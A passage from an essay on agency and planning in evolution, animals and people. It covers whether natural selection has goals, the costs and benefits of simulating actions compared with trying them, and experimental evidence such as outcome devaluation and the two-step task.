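The philosopher Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, reports that Okasha finds treating organisms as agents well grounded but thinks treating natural selection as an agent often goes too far. A biologist may usefully ask what a worker bee gains by eating eggs that other workers have laid, as if the bee wanted the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha doesn't think the bee really wants anything. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, also defends this way of thinking,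 which can be useful without being literally true.

Okasha thinks the tool works only where an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. In some fruit flies, genes on a male's X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y chromosome. This leaves the male with far fewer sperm, but the genes spread because more of the surviving sperm carry them. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. That helps the fluke, which must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who asked what the fly or the ant was trying to achieve would be puzzled, because neither effect benefits the animal itself.

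The flies also count against the idea that selection itself aims at fitness, because selection spread a trait that makes its carriers less fertile. According to Wilson, Okasha reviews the main mathematical attempts to show that selection maximises fitness and concludes that no theoretical argument justifies that claim in general. The models that come closest rely on assumptions that don't always hold.

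Wilson replies that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People often want incompatible things, and we still treat them as agents unless the conflict becomes extreme. He suggests that if we use psychological language freely, we could also say that a plant "tolerates" genes that make it male-sterile. This is a fair objection to using unity as a strict test for organisms. It gives less support to the view that natural selection has a goal, because selection lacks more than unity. No state in a population represents a future result and changes which mutants survive.

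### Can evolution learn?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry made a stronger case for intelligence in evolution. They argued that evolution can learn in a formal sense, because the mathematics of some evolutionary processes matches that of learning systems.

Genes regulate one another, and mutations can change how strongly they do so. Suppose an animal's environment sometimes favours long legs and sometimes short ones, but never a long left leg with a short right one. Selection will favour regulation that makes the legs grow together. Later mutations will tend to lengthen or shorten both at once, so fewer of them produce a lame animal. This resembles a simple form of learning in which connections grow stronger between things that have occurred together. Watson and Szathmáry argue that evolved regulation can also generalise, producing new combinations of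 traits that suit conditions the population has never encountered.

If they are right, past selection has shaped which variations in bodies are likely to arise. This is consistent with mutation being blind, since the future usefulness of longer legs still doesn't cause the DNA changes that produce them. These developmental tendencies are more like cached values than forward models, because they only record what has worked. So evolution may learn, but that wouldn't show that it foresees or intends anything.

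### Is prediction just selection in the head?

Campbell would have disputed the contrast because he thought that every shortcut around trial and error contains blind variation and selective retention at some level. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, explains his idea of a "vicarious selector", a stored piece of knowledge that eliminates candidates before the environment does. For example, someone who sees a wall doesn't have to walk into it. By 1995, Campbell used the word "knowledge" only for processes of this kind, such as vision, and no longer for the shape of an animal's body.

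On this view, the woman choosing a bus produces candidates and eliminates the bad ones, as evolution does, but faster and in her head. Even her expectations came from trial and error, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* says of practical knowledge in general.

The psychologist Liane Gabora (2013) denies that creative thinking is a selective process. Writing about Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, she argues that each sketch changed how he judged the next, so the sketches can't be treated as competitors judged by one standard. Standards can also change in everyday planning, as when someone checks the price of a taxi and only then realises how much she cares about money. But they shift in nature too. When beetles become better hidden, birds may become better at finding them, and biologists still call the result selection.

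A better reply is that thinking does involve selection, but it eliminates options in a different way. A variant disappears from a population when it fails to survive or reproduce. The woman rejects the usual bus because she *expects* it to make her miss the ferry, without having to miss it first. Her expectation exists before the outcome and can be wrong about it, unlike a bacterium's death. A reader of Douglas's essay similarly suggests that a predictive optimiser may contain selective parts but must also contain beliefs about the outside world. Those still count as beliefs even if they were formed by trial and error.

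It is also doubtful that all of this thinking is blind. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* reads Campbell as saying that when a rule of thumb narrows a search, the narrowing uses existing knowledge, and only the search through what remains is blind. The woman, for example, considers buses and taxis but not hot-air balloons. If a defender of Campbell counts every choice with an uncertain result as blind, the theory becomes very hard to disprove. *Without Miracles* concedes that a selection theory of knowledge can be stated so that it is true by definition, though Cziko thinks it can also be stated in a testable form. The version that is true by definition can't tell us whether planning and natural selection work in the same way.

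### When selection favours prediction

Selection without foresight has produced animals that have it. Predicting uses energy and time, so it should spread only where it brings in more than it costs. Imagine birds that feed either in a wood or on the shore. Birds of one type always go to the wood, and find food there with probability *p*. Birds of another type predict where the food will be and are right with probability *q*, but their larger brains cost them a fraction *c* of a day's food. The predicting birds do better if

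*q* − *c* > *p*.

With *q* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.1, predicting is better than always going to the wood if the wood has food on fewer than 80% of days. If the wood has food on 95% of days, the birds do better by always going there. If the food moves so erratically that predictions are right only 60% of the time, predicting is worth 0.5 after subtracting *c*, and always going to the wood is better if it has food on more than half of all days. Prediction is most useful when the environment changes in ways an animal can anticipate.

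Even then, the animal might not need a forward model. If food turns up on the shore whenever the wind is from the west, selection could produce birds that simply fly towards the shore in a west wind. Okasha describes a spider, *Portia*, that seems to plan its detours. It scans the terrain, then goes around an obstacle to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. According to the experiments he cites, the spider chooses its direction using a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view.

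Fixed rules work poorly when there are too many situations to have a rule for each. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares a driver who memorises the turns from one place to another with one who learns the street map. In a town with 50 destinations, the first driver would need 2,450 routes to get from any of them to any other. The second can work out each route when she needs it, including a way around a closed road. A reader of Douglas's essay similarly guesses that natural selection produces predictors where conditions vary too much from place to place for selection to handle every case directly.

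*The Road to Wanting* retells the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre's observations of digger wasps. A wasp leaves a cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she goes inside to check it. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, up to forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. It is unclear whether she learned from what happened or just had a slightly better set of rules.

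*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's if planning had brought no benefit below the human level. A little foresight is plausibly better than none, but larger brains could also have evolved for other reasons, such as sharper senses or control of a bigger body.

Animals that can predict outcomes still need to want some of them, and natural selection has no goal for them to inherit. It favoured appetites that usually led to offspring, such as those for food and sex. A couple who use contraception foresee that sex could lead to pregnancy and deliberately prevent it.

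## When is simulating an action cheaper than trying it?

An engineer can calculate which design for a railway bridge will bear the load and build only that one. This is much cheaper than building one design after another and sending a train over each. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking in general saves effort in this way.

On Craik's account, a thinker translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to other symbols, and then translates the result back, for example by building a bridge. Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of several frequencies as tides do, so its output closely followed the water level. For Craik, a model is anything that works in the same way as the process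 it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. He thought that only "cheapness, speed, and convenience" distinguish a model from what it models. Shipbuilders tested a small version of the Queen Mary in a tank, but using an ocean liner to test a toy boat's design would have none of these advantages.

Craik suspected that nervous systems form a "small-scale model" of an animal's surroundings and its own possible actions. With such a model, the animal could try out alternatives in its head and avoid a danger it hasn't met yet. Karl Popper described the same advantage by saying that our hypotheses can die in our stead.

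Daniel Dennett ranked four kinds of creature by where they test their options. As *Some different ways to think* summarises it, natural selection alone shapes the behaviour of Darwinian creatures. Skinnerian creatures also learn during their lives through trial, reward and punishment. Popperian creatures, named after Popper, can try things out in their heads, and Gregorian creatures learn from their culture as well. A rat that relies on cached values is Skinnerian, and one that simulates is Popperian. The woman who looks up the tides before catching a ferry is Gregorian, because somebody else did the calculation for her.

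The ranking doesn't explain how one kind of creature could evolve into the next. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck pointed out that it isn't obvious how adjusting existing traits could produce behaviour that looks entirely new, and Dennett (2019) admits in reply that he gave the question too little attention. The advantage of simulating an action over trying it could explain why selection kept the ability once some animals had a little of it, but not how they came to have it.

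### Searching the map or the territory

Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. With a balance scale, she can take each rock in turn, discard it if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier one. This is a search in the territory, because she is handling the rocks themselves. She could also weigh every rock once, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there, which is a search in the map. She would then have to go back to the pile and find the right rock.

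She can make the spreadsheet before she has the reference weight or even knows the task. She can then use it for other tasks, such as finding the heaviest rock or a set of rocks that add up to 20 kilograms. A street map is also useful for many journeys, and surveying a whole town would rarely be worthwhile for just one.

Using the map also creates more chances for error than using the balance, which only has to work correctly. The scale may drift, she may round the weights too coarsely or mistype one, and she may pick up the wrong rock at the end if she didn't label them.

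Where information is stored affects how much work it takes to use. Deleting a spreadsheet row takes less work than moving a boulder, and it is easier to undo. The distinction between simulating an action and trying it is therefore real, even though a spreadsheet is physical too and a physical process uses the same information about weight whether it is in the rocks or in the computer's memory.

A more practical objection is that whoever makes the map has to decide what to put in it. If the map lists only the rocks' weights, it is useless when her next task is to find the most beautiful rock. How often she can reuse the map therefore depends on how well she guessed what she would need to know.

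She can also mix the two kinds of search. Using only the balance, she could sort 1,000 rocks by weight in roughly 10,000 comparisons. She can then find the right rock for any new reference weight in about ten comparisons, by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Searching the unsorted pile takes between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons for every new reference weight, so sorting first takes fewer comparisons in total starting somewhere between the sixth task and the eleventh. She could line up the rocks themselves and do without a map, but a line of rocks can't be in order of weight and of colour at once. She can quickly re-sort a spreadsheet by either.

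A model can also help someone choose which action to try first. If one of a bridge's 1,000 struts fails under load, an engineer can identify it by calculating the forces, then reinforce only that strut. Without the calculation, an engineer reinforcing struts one at a time in random order would reinforce about 500 others on average before reaching it.

### When a model pays for itself

Suppose an agent faces a series of tasks, each with ten options it hasn't met before. Trying an option in the world takes 10 units of effort, so trying all ten takes 100. The agent could instead spend 200 units once to build a model. Simulating an option then takes 0.1 units, so simulating all ten takes 1, and carrying out the chosen option takes 10. Mistakes in the model add an average of 5 units per task. Each task then takes 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 units, plus a share of the original 200.

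Over *n* tasks, the total is 100*n* for trying and 200 + 16*n* for simulating with the model. Trying has the lower total after two tasks (200 versus 232), but simulating has the lower total from the third task onward (248 versus 300 after three).

This assumes that every task is new. If the same task kept coming back, the agent without a model would spend 100 the first time and then 10 each time to repeat the best option. The agent with the model would never recover its initial 200, so cached values suit that situation better. The model's accuracy also matters. If mistakes add 50 per task instead of 5, the agent with the model has the lower total only from the sixth task, and if they add 89 or more, it never does.

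Suppose every real trial also carries a 1% chance of death. An agent that tries all ten options on a task has about a 9.6% chance of dying (1 − 0.99¹⁰), while an agent that simulates them and carries out one has a 1% chance. Over three tasks, the chances rise to about 26% and 3%. If the agent can build the model safely, the model may be worth 200 even for a single task.

The danger here is the same for every option. A good model could lower the risk further by predicting which options are deadly, but an agent whose model left out a cliff might walk off it. An agent that learns only from its own trials can't learn from a fatal one, because it doesn't survive to lower that option's score. It needs a near miss, or an inherited fear of heights that evolved because less cautious relatives of its ancestors fell to their deaths.

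### What simulation costs

Simulating every possible sequence of actions soon takes a lot of computation. The maze, for example, has 244 million sequences of twelve moves. Backward induction can reduce this work, and intentions can also reduce it by ruling out options.

Prediction errors also accumulate. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right and depends on the one before, a ten-step prediction has about a 60% chance of being right throughout, and a twenty-step prediction about 36%. Someone actually walking somewhere can see where she is after each step. So it often makes sense to predict a few steps, take one, look, and predict again.

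An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value also tends to choose one that its model overestimates. Suppose ten options are each worth 50, but the model's estimates vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 65, but the agent will still get 50. With 1,000 such options, the highest estimate will average about 82, so a more thorough search only increases the gap between the estimate and the result. This does no harm here because the options are equally good, but when options differ in value, the agent may choose an overestimated option over a better one.

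For example, a driver's map may still show a bridge that a flood has washed away. If she chose a route at random, she would seldom reach that part of the river. But if the bridge would have been a short cut, she will choose it when she plans with the map, because the map is wrong. An agent that tries actions in the world can be misled by a lucky result, but it will discover that the bridge is gone when it tries to cross. Craik expected models to fail in this way, because a model is only an analogy and must break down somewhere.

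### The price of stopping to think

Simulating takes time that the agent could use to do something else. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a model of an animal that weighs this cost. It can act immediately on its cached values, or it can take longer and work out what an action will lead to. It stores a range of likely values for each action as well as a single score. It deliberates about an action if

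value of perfect information > *R* × *τ*.

*τ* is how long the deliberation takes, and *R* is the animal's recent average reward per unit of time. Their product is the reward the animal can expect to miss while it thinks.

Perfect information about an action is valuable only if it could change the choice, either by showing that the action that currently looks best is worse than the second best, or by showing that another action is better than both. Suppose a rat expects 8 units of reward from lever A and 5 from lever B, but is unsure about B, which has a 20% chance of yielding 13 and an 80% chance of yielding 3. If the rat learned B's true value, it would have a one in five chance of gaining 5 units by switching to B, so the information is worth 1 unit on average. If deliberating takes two seconds and the rat has been earning 0.3 units per second, it gives up 0.6 units to deliberate, which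 is worthwhile. If it has been earning 0.8 units per second, it gives up 1.6 units and would do better to press lever A at once.

The animal makes this comparison from stored information, so it doesn't have to deliberate about whether to deliberate. Keramati and colleagues assume that the comparison takes very little time.

In one simulation, an animal got food by pressing a lever, and the food became poisonous after either 40 or 240 rounds of training. After 40 rounds, the animal was still deliberating, and it immediately began to choose the lever and the alternative equally often. After 240 rounds, its behaviour didn't change at first, because it had stopped deliberating after almost 100. But no food arrived during the test, so its average reward fell. The animal then gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate, and eventually it started to do so again.

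When two levers gave different foods of equal value, the simulated animal kept deliberating even after 240 rounds, because neither lever's score became clearly higher than the other's. Keramati and colleagues predict that a habit will form if one food is clearly better. Daw and colleagues' earlier theory predicts continued deliberation in both cases, so an experiment with unequal foods could help decide between the two theories.

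Their model also fits an experiment in which people took longer to start responding while they were working out the rules of a task, and again after the rules changed. The movement itself took the same time throughout. The model fits reaction times in unpractised people less well. These rise with the logarithm of the number of options, whereas the model predicts a linear rise.

The model's biggest simplification is that it assumes deliberation always gives the right answer. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that this fails at the start of an unfamiliar task, when the animal has nothing to base its predictions on and thinking wastes time. The simulated animal would also deliberate just as readily with a bad model of the world as with a good one. Viejo, Girard and Khamassi (2016), in *[Re] Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed process*, reprogrammed the model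 and got the same results for the lever that gave poisonous food. This is a useful check on the calculations, but it adds no evidence about real rats.

### Hunters on land and in water

Whether planning is worth the effort also depends on the surroundings. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) starts from the fact that vertebrates could see about 100 times as far once they moved onto land, some 380 million years ago. An animal that sees a predator from far away has time to plan.

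Simulated prey on a grid of 15 by 15 squares tried to reach a safe square at least fourteen moves away. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random for the rest. One kind of prey planned by imagining up to 5,000 future states before each move, and planned again after the predator had moved. If all four directions are open at each step, 5,000 states are enough to look only six moves ahead. The other kind relied on habit, picking a path by which the planning prey had survived and following it to the end, whatever the predator did.

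The first grids represented open water and had no obstacles. The prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Planning helped more when the prey could see further, but habit did about as well as planning at every distance. The successful escape routes were all similar and tended to follow the edges.

On land, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver made 20 layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. Habit again did about as well as planning when there were very few obstacles or a great many. In between, where patches of cover alternated with open ground as in a savanna, the planning prey survived significantly more often. It hid behind obstacles and sometimes moved back and forth to stay out of sight. In the layouts with the most varied escape routes, planning prey that could see only five squares or fewer did no better than prey acting on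 habit with full vision.

The prey didn't have to plan all the time. A third kind of prey followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when it entered or crossed areas with many ways in and out. Its survival rate wasn't significantly different from that of prey that planned every move.

Habit is unusually rigid in these simulations. Cached values could include a separate score for each combination of the prey's and predator's positions, of which there are at most 225 × 225, or 50,625. A prey that had learned these scores could turn away from an approaching predator without predicting anything, though learning them all would take a great deal of dangerous practice. So the results show that responding to the predator's movements helps prey in patchy terrain, but they don't show that only planning could produce those responses.

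Unlike a real animal, the simulated planner also had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, and the predator waited while the planner deliberated. In a real chase, the predator would get closer during even a second of deliberation. Mugan and MacIver say the link with the evolution of planning is possible, and mention exceptions in water, such as groupers and moray eels that hunt together.

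### How people ration planning

People also seem to plan more in some situations than in others. Kool et al. (2018) review research that treats the competition between habit and planning as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks, and research on how the two can work together.

Time pressure makes it harder to think before acting. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, people had 600 milliseconds to respond and were told to choose the response more likely to earn a reward. A habitual sequence influenced their choices whether it agreed or conflicted with the better response, but had little or no influence when both responses were equally likely to earn a reward. On those trials, however, people became markedly slower and made more errors.

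This is odd if people deliberate only when it is worthwhile, because it makes no difference which of two equally good responses they pick. They may have deliberated needlessly, or the competition between two equally strong tendencies may have taken longer to resolve without any deliberation. Reaction times alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Researchers are still working out how habits and goals interact when people have to act fast. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) measured habitual and goal-directed control at the same time in 60 people, using a task in which the required action sometimes matched a habit and sometimes went against it.

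How much someone cares about the result should also matter. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* simulates performance on tasks such as the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. With low motivation, a strong habit of reading the word produced quick, inaccurate answers. With high motivation, answers were generally fast and accurate, and a stronger habit made them only slightly worse. These results are simulated, so they show only what a theory predicts people will do.

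*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* argues that researchers should ask which parts of the process depend on goals. Asking whether a whole action comes from habit or from planning may be a mistake. A woman on her way to a ferry may walk to the bus stop without thinking about the route, but she is walking there only because she decided to go to the island. She plans only the part of the journey where a mistake would make her miss the ferry.

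### Ten keys

These differences between simulating and trying explain why an ability to simulate is useful, but they don't show that intention consists in simulating. Kelvin's machine predicted the tide so that people didn't have to wait for it, yet the machine intended nothing. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, whether a rat stops to think can depend on how much reward it has received in the last few minutes. It would be strange if that recent reward also determined whether the rat was pressing the lever on purpose.

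Trial and error can also be cheaper when an action is clearly intentional. Suppose a real trial costs 0.5 instead of 10, with the other figures unchanged. Trying all ten options then costs 5, while simulating them and carrying out one costs 6.5, even if the model is free. A woman at a cellar door with ten similar keys is in roughly this position, so it makes sense for her to try them one after another. She opens the door on purpose, expecting one of the keys to work, without predicting what each will do and comparing the results. If a wrong key set off an alarm, she would do better to work out first which one fits, but that wouldn't make her opening the door any more intentional.

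## Do animals and people choose by simulating outcomes?

Predicting what a lever will produce before pressing it would often help a rat, but that doesn't show that rats make such predictions. Experiments give good evidence that rats can know what their actions produce and act on that knowledge. It is harder to show that an animal simulates possible futures step by step before choosing. The best evidence that people do this comes from games.

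### A belief and a desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell whether an animal's act is intentional, which they restated and defended against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). To count as intentional, the act must come from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the act causes that outcome, and the two must combine rationally. This resembles Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but Heyes and Dickinson wanted something that experimenters could test on animals that can't talk. An experimenter can change what the animal wants or what its act produces, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

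Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's action depends on its desire for the outcome. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported two experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received another type whatever they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for and a second group an aversion to the free food. In a test where no food arrived, the first group pressed the lever less than the second.

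The free food helps rule out other explanations. If illness had simply made the rats sluggish, both groups should have slowed down equally. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding food during the test matters because a rat relying on a cached value, like the second rat in the two-lever example, could otherwise learn to press less by tasting the nasty pellets. According to *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019), other researchers have since found the same effect in monkeys and people.

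To test for the belief, experimenters change the link between the act and the outcome and leave the outcome as attractive as before. One measure of the link is

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press).

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so that Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter starts delivering free pellets in 5% of the other seconds, Δ*P* falls to zero. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but a rat that pressed because it believed pressing brought food should now press less. In an omission schedule, a harsher version of this test, pressing prevents the food from arriving.

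It is less clear how a rat would come to have such a belief. *Actions and Habits* (2018) proposes that the belief depends on how closely the rat's rate of acting has correlated with its rate of reward. If every tenth press earns a pellet, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many pellets. If a pellet becomes available once a minute and the next press collects it, pressing faster gains almost nothing, so the correlation is weak and the rat should be more likely to press out of habit. In *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on timed schedules like the second and found evidence against it. Rats can pass the devaluation test, but there is no settled account of how they learn what their actions do.

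### Chicks that chased their food away

Heyes and Dickinson's best-known example of an animal failing the belief test is a chick walking towards food. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry young chicks in a straight runway with a food cup they already knew. A machine moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so a chick that started 10 centimetres from the cup and walked 10 centimetres towards it ended up 20 centimetres away. To eat, the chick had to walk 10 centimetres the other way and let the cup catch up. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

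Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. The chicks that only had to walk further succeeded on 99% of trials when the cup alone moved, and on 94% when all their visible surroundings moved with it. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 35% and 22% of trials in the same two conditions. Some of them ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the machine off at the end, every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials.

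Some chicks did learn, at least for a while. When only the cup moved, nearly all the chicks managed at some point to start from the furthest position and eat. They walked to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, then turned round. But as they got better at this, they started turning too early, saw the cup and chased it away again. One chick in the harder condition failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up until the tape was straight in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others.

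Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a chick which reaches the food on about 30% of its attempts could reasonably keep believing that walking towards food is how to get it. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the example of a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The food then returned, the signal became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If the pigeon had stopped because it believed that pecking prevented the food from coming, the food's return should have confirmed that belief.

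The pigeon is stronger evidence against Allen and Bekoff than the chicks are, because succeeding led it to make the mistake again. But the chicks that learned to use the tape and then lost the skill seem fairly similar.

Hershberger drew a different conclusion from his experiment. Following the control theorist William Powers, he thought that a chick intends to see the cup get closer, and that its legs move automatically to reduce the difference between what it intends to see and what it sees. This is the error correction that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, except that in the experiment each correction had the opposite of its usual effect. On his reading, the chicks had intentions but couldn't choose the means. Heyes and Dickinson count an action as intentional only if the choice of means also depends on a belief. The results fit both views, since they show that an animal can steer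 towards a goal without a usable prediction of where its steps will take it.

They also don't show that chicks can only follow what is in front of them. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) let chicks see a goal through an obstacle, but the chicks lost sight of it as they walked around. Beyond the obstacle were two correct compartments and two incorrect ones. The chicks tended to turn towards the correct side, which suggests that they kept track of where the goal was. But it is easier to remember where a hidden object is than to learn that walking now has the opposite effect.

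### Tasting the sugar again

An animal can also fail the devaluation test because the experimenter hasn't changed what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. Thirst changes how hard these rats work for the solution only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. Someone who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats didn't know what they were working for.

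Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that making rats ill after a reward may not reduce every action that earned it. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and for one session rewarded them with sugar solution. Straight after that session, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often.

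A rat that simulated the whole sequence, from chain to lever to disgusting sugar, should have performed both actions less. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the session, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. The rats that tasted it again also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to taste the sugar again to discover that it no longer likes it. Likewise, a person may discover that she no longer likes prawns only when she next eats one.

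This explains the first action well but not the second, which declined without the extra taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that actions close to food are partly driven by signals associated with it, much as the sight of the cup drew the chicks. An action can therefore decline after devaluation for reasons unrelated to any belief about what it causes. For this reason, *Actions and Habits* requires the effect of devaluation to depend on the relation between the action and its outcome. Adams and Dickinson's rats had probably had enough experience of the devalued food, because they became ill after several meals of it.

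### Passing the test without looking ahead

Even a clean result doesn't show how disgust with the pellets leads the rat to neglect the lever. The rat might think of the lever, predict a pellet and remember that pellets are now disgusting, which would be a very short simulation. Or the association might run from pellet to lever, as in ideomotor theory. Wanting a pellet would then bring the lever to mind, and a rat that no longer wanted pellets would stop thinking of the lever, without ever predicting what pressing it would lead to.

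A third possibility is a stored predictive map, which researchers also call a successor representation. For each action *a*, the animal stores a number *M*(*a*, *s′*) that says how much it can expect to be in each later state *s′*, with distant visits counting for less. If *R*(*s′*) is what that state is currently worth, the value of the action is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *M*(*a*, *s′*) × *R*(*s′*).

Suppose turning left in a maze leads to a blue room and then to cheese, while turning right leads to a green room and then to nuts. Each further step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. For the left turn, the rat has stored 1 for the blue room and 0.9 for the cheese. If cheese is worth 10 and nuts are worth 6, turning left has a value of 9 and turning right has a value of 5.4. When cheese makes the rat ill, the value of turning left drops to 0 at once. The rat has already stored where left turns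 end up, so it doesn't have to imagine walking through the blue room.

Changing the route reveals whether a rat is using a stored map. Suppose cheese is still good, but an experimenter swaps the exits of the two rooms, then places the rat in each room and lets it find out where the exit leads. A rat that simulates can combine "left leads to blue" with "blue now leads to nuts", and will turn right for the cheese. A rat with a stored map hasn't made either turn since the swap, so its map still has 0.9 for cheese under "left", and it turns left.

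In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people tasks in which either the rewards or the routes changed. People adjusted their choices after both kinds of change, but more when the rewards had changed. If they had relied only on a simple stored map, they shouldn't have adjusted to a new route without travelling it from the start. They should have handled both changes equally well if they had relied only on accurate simulation. People probably use both a stored map and something more flexible, which might be simulation at the moment of choice or mental revision of the map beforehand.

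### The two-step task

Most research on human planning has asked how much choices depend on cached values and how much on a model of what leads to what. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to separate the two. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. They first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. On the coloured screen, people chose between two more symbols, either of which might pay money. The chances of being paid changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

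The informative trials are those where a person reaches the unlikely screen and wins. Say the left symbol leads to pink 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the reverse. A woman chooses left, lands on blue and wins. If she goes by a cached value, she will be more likely to choose left again, because left was followed by money. If she uses a model, she will be more likely to choose right, because blue now looks better and right usually leads there. If her win raises the value she gives to blue by 0.1, the value of right rises by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the value of left by only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

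Daw and colleagues found signs of both. Across the group, people repeated rewarded choices, as cached values would lead them to, but how much they did so depended on whether the usual screen had come up. They then fitted a formula that mixes the two scores for each action,

score(*a*) = *w* × (model score) + (1 − *w*) × (cached score).

The median value of *w* was 0.39, so the typical person relied somewhat more on cached values. People differed a lot, and only 7 of the 17 individually showed clear signs of both.

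They also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards, reflected both kinds of score, although many researchers had thought it followed cached values alone. It reflected the model's scores more strongly in people whose choices relied more on the model. This makes it less likely that two wholly separate systems compete for control, although scans of this kind can't show that the activity caused the choices.

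Later researchers have questioned what the figure of 39% means, partly because the original task gave people little reason to plan. People who could plan might not have bothered. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* examined this problem, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* uses data from both the original task and a newer version in which planning earns more reward.

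Another problem is that someone might plan with ready-made sequences of actions. If "left, then the upper symbol" has just won money, she may choose the whole sequence again, and her first choice will look as if it came from a cached value. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports two experiments designed to distinguish these explanations, and finds that people use both cached values and action sequences.

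In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people given more detailed instructions relied almost entirely on a model. They also showed that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to mix planning with cached values, and that many participants had mistaken ideas. Some of the 61% that Daw and colleagues attributed to cached values may therefore have been planning based on a misunderstanding.

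The 39% may instead be too high. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a person could learn a rule such as "after winning on blue, choose right". She would then appear to use a model when she was only following a rule that had worked before. A stored predictive map would also produce this appearance, because the chances of getting from each symbol to each screen never changed. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* simulates the task with such a map, representing the hippocampus, and cached values, representing part of the striatum. Together they produce a mixture like the one in people's choices.

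The two-step task therefore provides good evidence that people use their knowledge of which screen follows which symbol, but only weak evidence that they picture the screens before choosing.

### Places ahead of the rat

Brain recordings might show simulation more directly. Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers can record dozens of these "place cells" together and estimate which place their activity represents, which is sometimes not where the rat is standing.

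Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a choice point in a maze, the place represented by activity in the hippocampus moved ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. An animal comparing two routes might well show this pattern. But because the activity covered both paths, its presence alone didn't indicate which one the rat would take, and the experimenters didn't manipulate the activity to test whether it affected the choice.

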